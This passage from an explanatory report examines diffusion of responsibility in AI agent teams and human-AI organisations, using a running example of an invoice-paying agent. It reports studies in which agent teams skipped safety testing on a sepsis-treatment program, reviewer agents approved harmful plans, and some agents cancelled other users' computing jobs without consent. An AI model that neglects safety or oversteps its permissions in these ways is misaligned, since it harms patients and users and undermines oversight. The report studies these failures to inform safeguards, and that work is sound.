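| Reliance on another checker | She catches fewer errors when she thinks someone else will check, or already has | Tell her that hers is the only check on some randomly chosen invoices |
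| Trust in the machine | She catches fewer errors as the agent's record improves, even when she is the only checker | Show her the same flawed memo as the agent's work or as a clerk's |
| Fatigue | She catches fewer errors late in a session and recovers after a break | Compare her first and last hours on similar invoices |
| Lost skill | She misses errors even when rested, working alone and warned to be suspicious | Have her process some invoices without the agent, and compare the results with her earlier work |

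These comparisons need errors that the firm already knows about. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting them in the agent's output, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. The firm would need about 40 planted errors in each condition to reliably detect a drop in the manager's catch rate from 80% when she is the only checker to 50% when she has a colleague. At one a day, that would take about four months. The firm would have to stop any planted payment that she approved, and should account for the fact that more frequent errors may make her more alert.

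Existing experiments rarely separate the causes this cleanly. Managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work held themselves less accountable and asked for more reviews, which suggests they were relying on others. But they may also have trusted an established AI employee more than a new tool. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot was both another checker and a reliable machine.

Fixing one cause of reduced checking can make another worse. If the two finance managers are relying on each other, the firm could make only one of them responsible for each payment. But if the same manager then has to approve all 60 invoices a day, she will have less energy to check them carefully, even though she has more reason to. Splitting the invoices between the two managers would avoid this, as long as each knows which payments are hers and that nobody else will check them.

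## Do teams of AI agents also neglect shared responsibility?

The firm might replace its invoice agent with several: one to read each invoice, one to match it to an order, one to check the supplier's bank details and one to write the memo. The finance manager would then be responsible for all of them. If a supplier sent a paid invoice again under a new number, the firm would pay twice even if every agent followed its instructions exactly, because no agent was assigned to search the archive.

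In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a "task verification gap", in which the organisation checks each agent's part but no agent compares the final output with what the user wanted. They argue that an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent and for the business process it carries out. But faults are harder to trace when there are more agents, and some failures have no single faulty step. Few organisations were deliberately connecting several agents when the report was written in August 2026, although coding tools already start groups of agents to work on parts of a job.

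### One agent against nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the task into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents shared a folder but could not message one another. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs per model in each set-up.

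In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and the instructions described a missed case as fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000, which is impossible. If it treats *n* of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

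(4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*))/100 = 500 + 35*n*.

With $1,000 per patient, the program can treat at most 14 people, so it catches half the cases at best. To catch 95%, it must treat at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to miss each one.

In another task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The two goals, keeping misinformation to 5% and reaching five million views, also conflicted because misinformation attracted more views. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and, in the second, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

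| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent, sepsis | Same comparison, recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

A 59-point fall means missing about 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A firm therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or of the team on a different task, to predict how a team will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for dubious requests such as evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single agents, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

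The sepsis and recommender gaps measure how far the team's compromise between two goals differs from the single agent's, which the study treats as the right one. A team that treats fewer patients, for example, also spends less. Catching a duplicate invoice is both safer and cheaper, so the two goals don't conflict, and we can infer little from these figures about how often a team of invoice agents would pay twice.

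### Testing, discovering and fixing

To prevent harm in the sepsis task, an agent has to run the finished program on real data, see that it discharges patients who need treatment, and try to fix the program. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent took each step, with a quotation as evidence. If an agent saw harm, the model also recorded whether that agent said another agent should fix the problem or argued that it didn't need fixing.

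Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the whole program less often than single agents did, even though a team counted as having tested it if any of its nine agents did. If a single agent tested half the time, for example, and each of the nine independently did the same, only about one team in 500 would fail to test. Teams also discovered harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it. Unlike the extra listeners in the bystander experiments, the extra agents did not make up for each one being less likely to act.

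Keeping to an assigned module is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites other agents' code without permission can also cause harm. But the manager agent had divided up the program without making anyone responsible for the safety of the whole.

Srinivasan and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. They estimated the average gap between single agents and teams across the five models, then estimated it again after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. If these behaviours explain the gap, the second estimate should be smaller, because teams and single agents that behave alike should score alike.

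| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining gap in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and discovery | 16.8 |
| Testing, discovery and an attempted fix | 3.9 |

Accounting for all three behaviours reduces the gap from 24.1 to 3.9, or by 84%. The largest drop comes when the analysis adds attempted fixes, but agents can only fix harm they have discovered, so this drop also includes some of the benefit of looking. It therefore doesn't show that failing to act matters more than failing to look. In the final model, runs in which agents tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than runs with none of these behaviours. Runs in which agents discovered harm but did not try to fix it scored 8 points lower, presumably because the agents left a bad program unfixed.

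The 84% is not a causal estimate. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, but something else could have affected both the agents' behaviour within each set-up and the score. The annotating model also had each run's final result. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, but it may still have found neglect more readily in runs that had gone badly, which would inflate the figure.

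On the recommender task, accounting for the same behaviours shrinks the gap by only 16%, from 12.4 points to 10.4, and even this could be due to chance. Teams discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they rarely had any to fix or ignore. The estimate is fairly precise, so a larger experiment would probably also find a small effect.

Something else must explain most of the recommender gap, perhaps how the manager agent divided the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a similar recommender task. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while teams almost always left the safeguards out. Shen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that requirements tend to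 disappear when nobody writes them into the smaller tasks. If so, the harm begins before any agent has a finished program to test.

### Which remedies worked

Review did not reliably close the gap, whether separate reviewers, the other coding agents or the manager agent did the checking, even when the researchers told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. In the earlier study, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One agent had written a fairly balanced ranking program but approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. The invoice firm therefore has reason not to expect much from a reviewing agent that sees only the work of the agent before it.

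Srinivasan and colleagues also told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. This did not close the sepsis gap either, nor did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager agent. Results were better when the manager agent made one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead's instructions were much the same as those of the eight agents that shared responsibility, though not identically worded, so it may matter that only one agent has the job.

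The table shows how much some of the remedies raised a team's safety score, averaged across the five models:

| Set-up | Gain over the ordinary team, sepsis | Gain over the ordinary team, recommender | Share of sepsis gain explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
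| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |

The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. On the sepsis task, a group chat recovered most of the loss for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6. The safety lead more than made up the loss for both models, but recovered only about two-thirds of it for Opus 4.7. On the recommender task, the lead's average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

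The safety document specified what the whole system had to do to be safe. The manager agent wrote it before dividing the work and gave it to every coding agent. Teams with the document did not test more or discover more harm, and accounting for those behaviours barely reduced its benefit, from 15.2 points to 14.4. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it works by making agents more cautious within their own modules. For instance, an agent writing the rule for borderline patients might decide to treat them, leaving less harm to discover later.

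An invoice firm could use both approaches. A safety lead could send an old invoice through the whole chain to see whether the agents recommended paying it again. The firm could also give the matching agent written instructions to treat two open orders from one supplier for the same amount as suspicious, even if nobody ran that test.

Combining the document and the lead was the most reliable remedy. On the recommender task, it brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. On the sepsis task, it raised teams to about 8 points above the single agent on average. The extra safety probably had a downside, since a program that catches more cases usually treats more patients.

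### When several parties could have prevented the outcome

The success of a single safety lead seems to fit a mathematical result in Naumov and Tao's *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), but they define diffusion differently. They consider a party responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome.

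One example is a bill that the US Congress passes and the President vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Similarly, if two finance managers must both approve a payment, either can stop it. Responsibility for every payment is therefore diffused between them, even if both check every invoice perfectly.

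Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out diffusion of responsibility only if it always reaches a point where one party can choose any of the possible outcomes alone. They call this an "elected dictatorship". With only two parties, one must have this power from the start. With three, a clerk could choose which of two managers decides alone whether to pay each invoice. The clerk cannot guarantee the result, and the other manager has no say.

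The proof covers procedures in which parties act in turn and know what the others have done. A secret majority vote among three managers also avoids diffusion, but only because no single manager can guarantee the result. By this definition, nobody is then responsible for it, which is unlikely to be what the firm wants.

Srinivasan and colleagues study behaviour instead. They test whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team, and they point out that the theorem does not predict their results. After the manager agent appoints a safety lead, the other coding agents can still edit the shared files, so several agents may still be able to prevent the harm. The lead may therefore improve the program without making responsibility less diffuse in the formal sense. Conversely, giving one party sole power to decide does not ensure that it will check anything.

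### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in these teams had common goals, but colleagues who each use their own agent may want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent per person with a single agent that served everyone. They used 77 simulated scenarios in four settings where people share a limited resource. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, as Paliskara and colleagues explain in a summary published in November. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents able to message one another:

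| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | An extra agent to direct the others |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents which changes mattered most |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% of urgent cases handled successfully | 70.5% | Stricter instructions about booking |
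| Group orders and bookings | Honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents | About half as often | Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages |

The computing budget most resembles the bystander experiments. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in groups of sixteen only 10% did. The average number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6, even though the group was four times as large. The larger groups also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Adding a team lead improved results at every size, which suggests that the agents had lacked someone to set priorities for the whole budget.

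Having a lead agent did not help with group orders, where the main problem seems to have been unread messages. The agent that paid had usually been sent the special request, but it often placed the order before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and let only a lead agent pay, 47% succeeded, about the same as when they reran the orders unchanged. When they instead blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

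A single agent serving everyone has sole responsibility and receives everyone's requests directly, whereas a team has neither advantage. The comparison cannot show how much each one contributes. At the clinic, better information alone would often not have been enough. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of the cases where the team failed to get the patient a suitable appointment.

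Separate agents make it hard for an overseer to find out why the group did badly. Each of sixteen researchers could explain what their own agent did, but nobody could explain why the group wasted most of its budget.

### Other models and human overseers

The evidence from *Aligning AI Teams* comes only from Claude models, and other models may behave differently. Shen, Zhu and colleagues did not find a similar gap in GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but neither model was a very good test. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow instructions such as how to format emails.

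When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents often interfered too much, which is almost the opposite of holding back. They cancelled or cut other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a difference in the other direction when they gave models wrong answers attributed to other AI systems. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such loss. Because the peers were always wrong, the experiment cannot show whether an agent is making less effort or giving in to a majority.

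Broader tests suggest that many failures begin when an agent doesn't notice a problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks where the team needed something done that was nobody's job. In one task, a supplier was about to raise its prices while a colleague who had an order to place was on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it before the increase, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders from it.

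Across all 18 models, agents showed signs of noticing the need in only 12% of 816 failures. In a closer study of six models, agents acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed it. The students in the seizure experiment, by contrast, had heard the man ask for help. "Diffusion of responsibility" may therefore be a misleading name for some of what happens in AI teams. A safety lead might help mainly because one agent now has instructions to look at the whole system, rather than because the others can no longer leave the problem to someone else.

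None of these experiments put a person in charge of the team. A human overseer might do the safety lead's job, or agents might check even less because they expect her to catch any mistakes. The invoice firm could test this by running already-paid invoices through the whole chain, telling the agents in some runs that a manager will review the result and in others that nobody will, and comparing how often they search the archive.

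## What does research on collaboration between organisations predict?

The invoice firm can run old invoices through its agent, but it does not control all the software the agent depends on. The vendor built the agent on a language model that another company, the developer, trained. The developer may update the model without knowing the firm exists. The vendor can change how the agent matches invoices but cannot see the archive of paid invoices.

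*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for uncertainty about whether a person or an AI system has the power to decide. When several companies are behind an agent, people may also be unsure which company has that power. Scholars of management and public administration have long studied organisations that depend on one another in this way, such as charities, car makers and fire services. Applying their findings to AI agents is an extrapolation.

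### Why partnerships stall

Huxham and Vangen (2009), in *Doing Things Collaboratively*, use "collaborative advantage" for what partners hope to achieve together that none of them could have achieved alone. They often saw "collaborative inertia" instead, where the partnership produced next to nothing, worked extremely slowly, or succeeded only after a painful struggle. They spent 15 years advising and training people in partnerships and recorded what those people said and did. This method can show how partnerships stall, but not how often they do or whether one organisation would have done the same job faster.

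Unclear aims are one cause. Partners have a joint aim, but each organisation and each person it sends also has separate aims. Partners may hide some of these aims or wrongly assume that everyone shares them. One company told Huxham and Vangen that it cared little about the declared purpose of its alliance and mainly wanted experience of doing business in China. An open discussion can expose differences that nobody can reconcile, so partners often settle for wording that no one could object to. The invoice firm and its vendor could both agree to "fast and accurate payment" without deciding how often the agent should hold back an invoice when its confidence is low.

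Partners may not agree on who belongs to the partnership. In *Ambiguity, complexity and dynamics in the membership of collaboration*, Huxham and Vangen (2000) report meeting people who managed a collaboration but could not name its members without looking them up. Members also join too many collaborations to attend to them all. A manager at a careers guidance organisation said it belonged to 56 partnerships. Huxham and Vangen also quote a former manager of an anti-poverty organisation who gave up on many joint projects because the meetings achieved nothing.

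Trust is usually weak at the start because partners often cannot choose one another. Huxham and Vangen suggest that partners begin with a modest task, take a small risk on each other, and attempt more once that task succeeds. But a reorganisation, or even one person changing jobs, can undo this progress.

A partner can have more power than the one that pays, though partners tend to think that whoever pays is in charge. In one car-industry venture, the British company held most of the shares, but the American company had more influence because investment analysts were watching and it could threaten to leave. Partners also gain power through smaller choices, such as drafting the contract or picking the date of a meeting.

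Finally, representatives find it hard to compromise because they must answer to their own organisations. The firm's IT team, for example, might expect to be blamed if the archive leaked but not if the firm paid an invoice twice. The team would then protect itself by refusing the agent access, even if that was bad for the firm.

Each cause suggests a prediction about agents:

| Cause of inertia | Prediction | Condition under which it should hold |
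|---|---|---|
| Unclear aims | The firm and vendor will disagree about when the agent should stop and ask, even after agreeing on its purpose | One gains from speed and the other pays for errors |
| Ambiguous membership | Warnings about the agent will miss someone who needs them | Some of the technology comes from subcontractors that the firm never deals with |
| Weak trust | Starting with small invoices will achieve more than negotiating the full system in advance | The model and the people involved stay the same long enough to build up a record |
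| Unequal power | The vendor's default settings will shape payments more than the firm's instructions do | The firm would find it expensive to change vendors |
| Separate accountability | Each organisation will guard against the errors its own superiors punish | Nobody has to answer for the joint result |

Inertia can arise even if everyone works quickly. Suppose giving the agent access to the archive takes three hours of work: one for the vendor to specify what it needs, one for a data protection officer to approve the request, and one for the IT team to make the change. If the request waits five working days at each step, the agent gets access after about 15 working days, however fast it works. In that time, the manager approves another 900 invoices at 60 a day.

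### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses, goes back to Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government officials. One common response to the problem is for the leader to take responsibility. Thompson objects that political leaders who do so usually suffer few consequences, while the search for anyone else responsible ends. Another response is to blame only the organisation, but this treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

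Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators can find responsible individuals more often than people assume. A person is responsible for an outcome if their action or inaction helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson interprets both conditions to leave less room for excuses.

One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose two finance managers were on duty and either would have approved the duplicate invoice. If the excuse worked for one, it would work for the other, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would have depended on it had nobody else been about to bring that result about.

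Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Anyone competent as head of finance would expect a manager with 60 invoices a day to skip some checks, so failing to foresee this particular duplicate is no excuse.

Describing the failure precisely also helps identify who is responsible. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to say who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, everyone in the invoice case contributed to the €48,000 loss, but the person who should have told the firm that the duplicate check needed the archive probably worked for the vendor.

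Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. Reformers cannot tell from phrases in its report such as "information was not shared" whose job to change. The invoice firm would have the same difficulty if it concluded only that "the archive was not consulted".

Sometimes the harm is still far greater than anything the individuals did wrong. For such cases, Thompson would appoint overseers to monitor how the organisation works and propose changes. If they neglect this and another failure follows, people will know whom to hold responsible, however many others contributed. He concedes that this involves even more people, though with "more precisely defined responsibilities".

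An overseer must be independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements can conflict because people often gain inside knowledge from friends and colleagues. The vendor's account manager may understand the agent but has a reason to play down its faults. The firm's internal auditor is more independent but may not know that the duplicate check depends on the archive.

If Thompson is right, a firm that makes one person responsible for the link between the vendor and the IT team should repeat fewer of its mistakes, provided that person can demand information from the vendor and get the agent's access changed. Without those powers, the person is only a seventh party added to the six already involved in the payment. Thompson supports the proposal with argument and case studies, but does not compare organisations that appointed overseers with those that did not.

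### Who should run the collaboration?

Appointing an overseer inside the firm does not settle who directs the companies outside it. Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* studies networks of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own. The members can govern such a network together, let one member lead it, or have a separate body run it. Two groups of wood-processing firms took the third approach, using non-profit organisations.

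Provan and Kenis predict which form will work best from four conditions:

| | Members govern together | One member leads | A separate body governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Widespread among members | Sparse, and centred on the leader | Moderate, with members monitoring the body |
| **Number of members** | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| **Agreement on goals** | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
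| **Need for skills that serve the whole network** | Low | Moderate | High |

The size of a collaboration matters because the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of members. Among *n* organisations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four organisations have 6 possible relationships and eight have 28. If one of the eight leads, it can coordinate the others through just seven relationships. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members.

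On balance, the conditions for the invoice agent best fit leadership by one member, so the theory predicts that a joint committee would work badly. The network of a developer, a vendor and a firm is small enough to govern jointly. But the firm and the developer may never have spoken, the vendor and the firm only partly agree on goals, and somebody needs the skill to test the whole system.

Who should lead is less obvious. The vendor knows how the agent works, but the firm has the archive and bears the loss. Provan and Kenis warn that a leader may put its own needs first and that the other members may then become less committed. A medium-sized firm also has little chance of directing a model developer with thousands of customers. It might instead direct the vendor and require it to deal with the developer.

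A separate body would make more sense if hundreds of firms used the same agent. They could pay an association to send planted duplicates through each new version, which would be cheaper than every firm running its own tests. The firms would have to agree on what to test and trust the association with information about their failures.

Provan and Kenis propose a theory but do not test it, and it may not apply to every agent. A firm that buys standard software and never speaks to the vendor has a contract but hardly a common goal. The theory fits better where the parties set up and maintain the agent together.

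An earlier comparison partly supports central coordination. In *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, Provan and Milward (1995) studied mental-health services in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson, and judged each city's network by how samples of clients, their families and their case managers said the clients were doing. Coordination through one core agency went with better outcomes, but having many links among all the agencies did not in itself. Stability, ample resources and direct control by an outside funder also seemed to help.

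Four cities are too few to tell four explanations apart. According to the Consortium on Collaborative Governance's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, Joerg Raab of Tilburg University presented a close replication with additional data. In 2015, Raab, Mannak and Cambré published a study of 39 Dutch crime-prevention networks. The effective networks combined central coordination with stability, and had either ample resources or a separate administrative body.

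These results suggest that, when people work with AI agents, giving one party the job of coordinating the rest will help more than adding meetings and message channels between all of them. This should hold if the coordinator has enough time and the arrangement is stable. If a vendor replaces the model every few months, much of the benefit may disappear, because what the parties have learned about the agent's mistakes may no longer apply.

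### One commander in an emergency

Some failures leave partners no time to negotiate. American fire services developed the incident command system in the 1970s to deal with this problem in large wildfires. One commander directs people from many agencies, who work in sections such as operations, planning and logistics. *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) examines how this hierarchy works when its members still belong to separate organisations.

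The system worked well enough against forest fires that the federal government made it the preferred approach to emergencies in general. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* examines why it seemed to fail in 2005, when Katrina flooded New Orleans. Fire crews often know the system and one another, but the hurricane response involved far more organisations, many of whose staff had little experience of incident command. Federal and state officials also disputed who was in charge. An organisation chart with one commander at the top could not by itself make up for this inexperience and conflict. Official reviewers nevertheless did not question the basic approach.

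Suppose a faulty update makes the agent change suppliers' bank details. Unlike the duplicate payment, which nobody noticed for a month, this would be an emergency. The firm's IT team can withdraw the agent's access, the vendor can restore the previous version, and the bank may be able to stop payments already sent. One person with authority to direct all three should limit the damage faster than if they first had to agree.

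This should hold only if the parties have accepted the commander's authority in advance and practised using it. It may also fail if the update affects hundreds of the vendor's customers at once, because each firm would have its own commander and all of them would be calling the same support desk.

### Close teams that work badly with each other

The vendor's engineers and the firm's finance staff are separate teams that depend on each other. Psychologists call this a multiteam system, in which two or more teams share at least one goal while each also pursues its own. The teams may belong to one organisation or to several.

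Things that help a team can harm the larger system it belongs to. Members of a close-knit team talk mostly to one another, develop their own shorthand and defend their own priorities, so they may be slow to tell outsiders about a problem. *Teams Won't Solve This Problem* (DeChurch and Zaccaro, 2010) discusses such countervailing forces. If the vendor's engineers all know that the duplicate check needs the archive, they may never think to write it down for a customer.

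More contact between teams does not always improve performance. In *Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems* (2012), Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied 233 systems, each made up of three specialised teams of six people. Direct coordination between ordinary members of different teams could harm performance. Coordination by leaders and designated go-betweens helped, but only if it centred on the team that mattered most for the task.

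The firm might therefore do better with one contact at the vendor and one in finance than with a chat channel that everyone can join. The contacts should concentrate on whichever team is critical at the time, such as the IT team while the agent still lacks access to the archive. This prediction applies to large, specialised teams. If the vendor has only two people, the manager can call them directly.

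### Where the comparison with organisations breaks down

Much of this research applies directly to the vendor and the firm's departments. The vendor is an organisation with investors, a reputation and a budget, and the departments have their own budgets, so work between them can stall for the same reasons as a partnership between charities. The research applies only by analogy when someone treats the agent itself as a partner.

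One reason to trust a human partner who has done well on a small task is that they may behave well on the next one to protect their reputation. An agent has no reputation or budget to lose, so this reason doesn't apply. Its record is still evidence of how it will behave, and that evidence also applies to identical copies. If an agent has handled 10,000 invoices well in one department, a copy with the same access should do about as well on similar invoices in another. But the copies will also make the same mistakes, so having one check another's work may add little. An update can also suddenly make the record obsolete.

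The problem of many hands may become easier to solve, because the firm can log what an agent does. It can also rerun the agent's decision, which no investigator can do with a human's. The firm could have the agent process the duplicate invoice 20 times with access to the archive and 20 times without. If the agent recommended payment 19 times without access and only once with it, the missing access almost certainly caused the difference.

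Such a test would not show why the vendor never told the IT team about the archive. The vendor may also hold the logs and have reasons not to release them, and the developer may have withdrawn the model version that made the mistake.

The firm can also switch the agent off, which would settle many disputes that a human partner could drag out. But if the firm has already reassigned the staff who used to process invoices, suppliers won't get paid when the agent is off. The vendor then has the same kind of power as the American car company, because the vendor can leave more easily than the firm can.

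Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like people in an organisation, agents divide up work, follow routines and share information. But human organisations also depend on motivation, identity, trust and moral accountability, whereas groups of agents depend on instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The multiteam research may therefore apply only partly to agents. They have no team loyalty that could make them keep quiet, but they can still lose information when they hand over work.

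Liu defines "contextual transaction cost" as the cost of keeping information usable as it moves between agents, tools and people. This includes the time spent on messages and checks, and the information lost when one agent summarises its work for the next. A group of agents is worth having only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diverse approaches and checking outweigh this cost plus the cost of computing and any added risk.

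Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven set-ups and scored efficiency by multiplying quality by the chance of success, then dividing the result by a measure that rose with cost. Set-ups copied from human organisations scored below a single agent, by 12.7 points for a committee of agents and 7.9 for a hierarchy with a manager agent. Agents that worked from a shared record of the task scored 7.6 points above the single agent, and a system that changed its structure to suit the task scored 11.4 above.

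These results depend heavily on what Liu assumed about the costs of handing over work. In trials with real language models, the single agent was the most efficient:

| Set-up, commercial models | Quality | Successful runs | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 12 of 12 | 81.4 |
| Agents working in sequence | 89.0 | 10 of 12 | 39.9 |
| Shared record | 94.1 | 12 of 12 | 45.1 |
| Structure adapted to the task | 92.6 | 12 of 12 | 53.6 |

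Twelve runs per set-up are too few to support firm conclusions about differences in quality, and several of the models were small and have since been surpassed by newer systems. The tasks were also easy enough that the single agent succeeded every time, which left little for a group to improve. The trials still give a reason to doubt that adding agents in familiar roles, such as manager or reviewer, will make a system work like a well-run department.

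Provan and Kenis's limit of six to eight members probably does not apply to agents either. In Liu's simulation, the best number of agents was one if they debated in ordinary prose, and five to ten if they exchanged information in a more structured form. The limit may well apply to the companies behind the agents, because they still have to coordinate through people.

Liu proposes that firms design an "interface organization" between agents and the people accountable for their work. It would specify which results can enter the human workflow, what evidence must come with them and where a person has to decide. For the invoice agent, one rule might be that every recommendation sent to the manager must include a list of the records the agent searched.

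Huxham and Vangen's advice to managers on collaboration is "don't do it unless you have to". The invoice firm might follow it by buying an agent from the company that already runs its accounting software and stores the archive. The agent could then check for past payments without anyone arranging access between companies. But the firm would depend on one supplier for both its accounts and its agent, and would find it harder to leave if either went wrong.

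## Who is blamed, and who is legally liable, when an agent causes harm?

When the firm discovers that it has paid €48,000 twice, the head of finance may first blame the manager who signed. The moral question is whether she deserves the blame, the psychological question is whether colleagues will blame her, and the legal question is whether she, the firm or the vendor must bear the loss. The answers can differ, so she might owe nothing but still lose a promotion because colleagues blame her.

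### Nobody, several people or the nearest person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. On this account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has the control that responsibility requires.

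Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. In one example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

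The manufacturer could, however, have predicted errors in general, because, as Matthias points out, a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make them. A manufacturer who knows this can foresee that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, and can program it never to leave anyone waiting for more than five minutes. Matthias concedes that manufacturers may be responsible for failing to warn buyers of such dangers. That leaves a gap only for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) takes the criticism further and traces the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. The duplicate payment was foreseeable, since the vendor knew that the check for duplicates needed the archive.

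Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. The responsibility Kiener has in mind is answerability, which means owing an explanation and justification to those harmed. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would disrespect the parents if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Other philosophers deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement he made.

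In one of Kiener's AI examples, an engineer, Carol, has designed a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. The sensors misread a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, since each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Whoever contributed more may have a stronger duty to explain, and it may be appropriate to ask that person first.

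By this reasoning, at least five parties may have to answer for the duplicate payment: the supplier's clerk, the vendor, the IT team, the head of finance and the manager. But the vendor and the IT team contributed mainly by not sharing information with each other, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise. This seriously limits the theory's use in oversight, where the whole problem is often that someone did not look or speak up.

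Kiener acknowledges a dilemma when many people are responsible. Questioning all of them is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to take responsibility voluntarily, so that others can question that person without injustice. It is doubtful that a manager has volunteered if her employer simply added the agent's payments to her job description.

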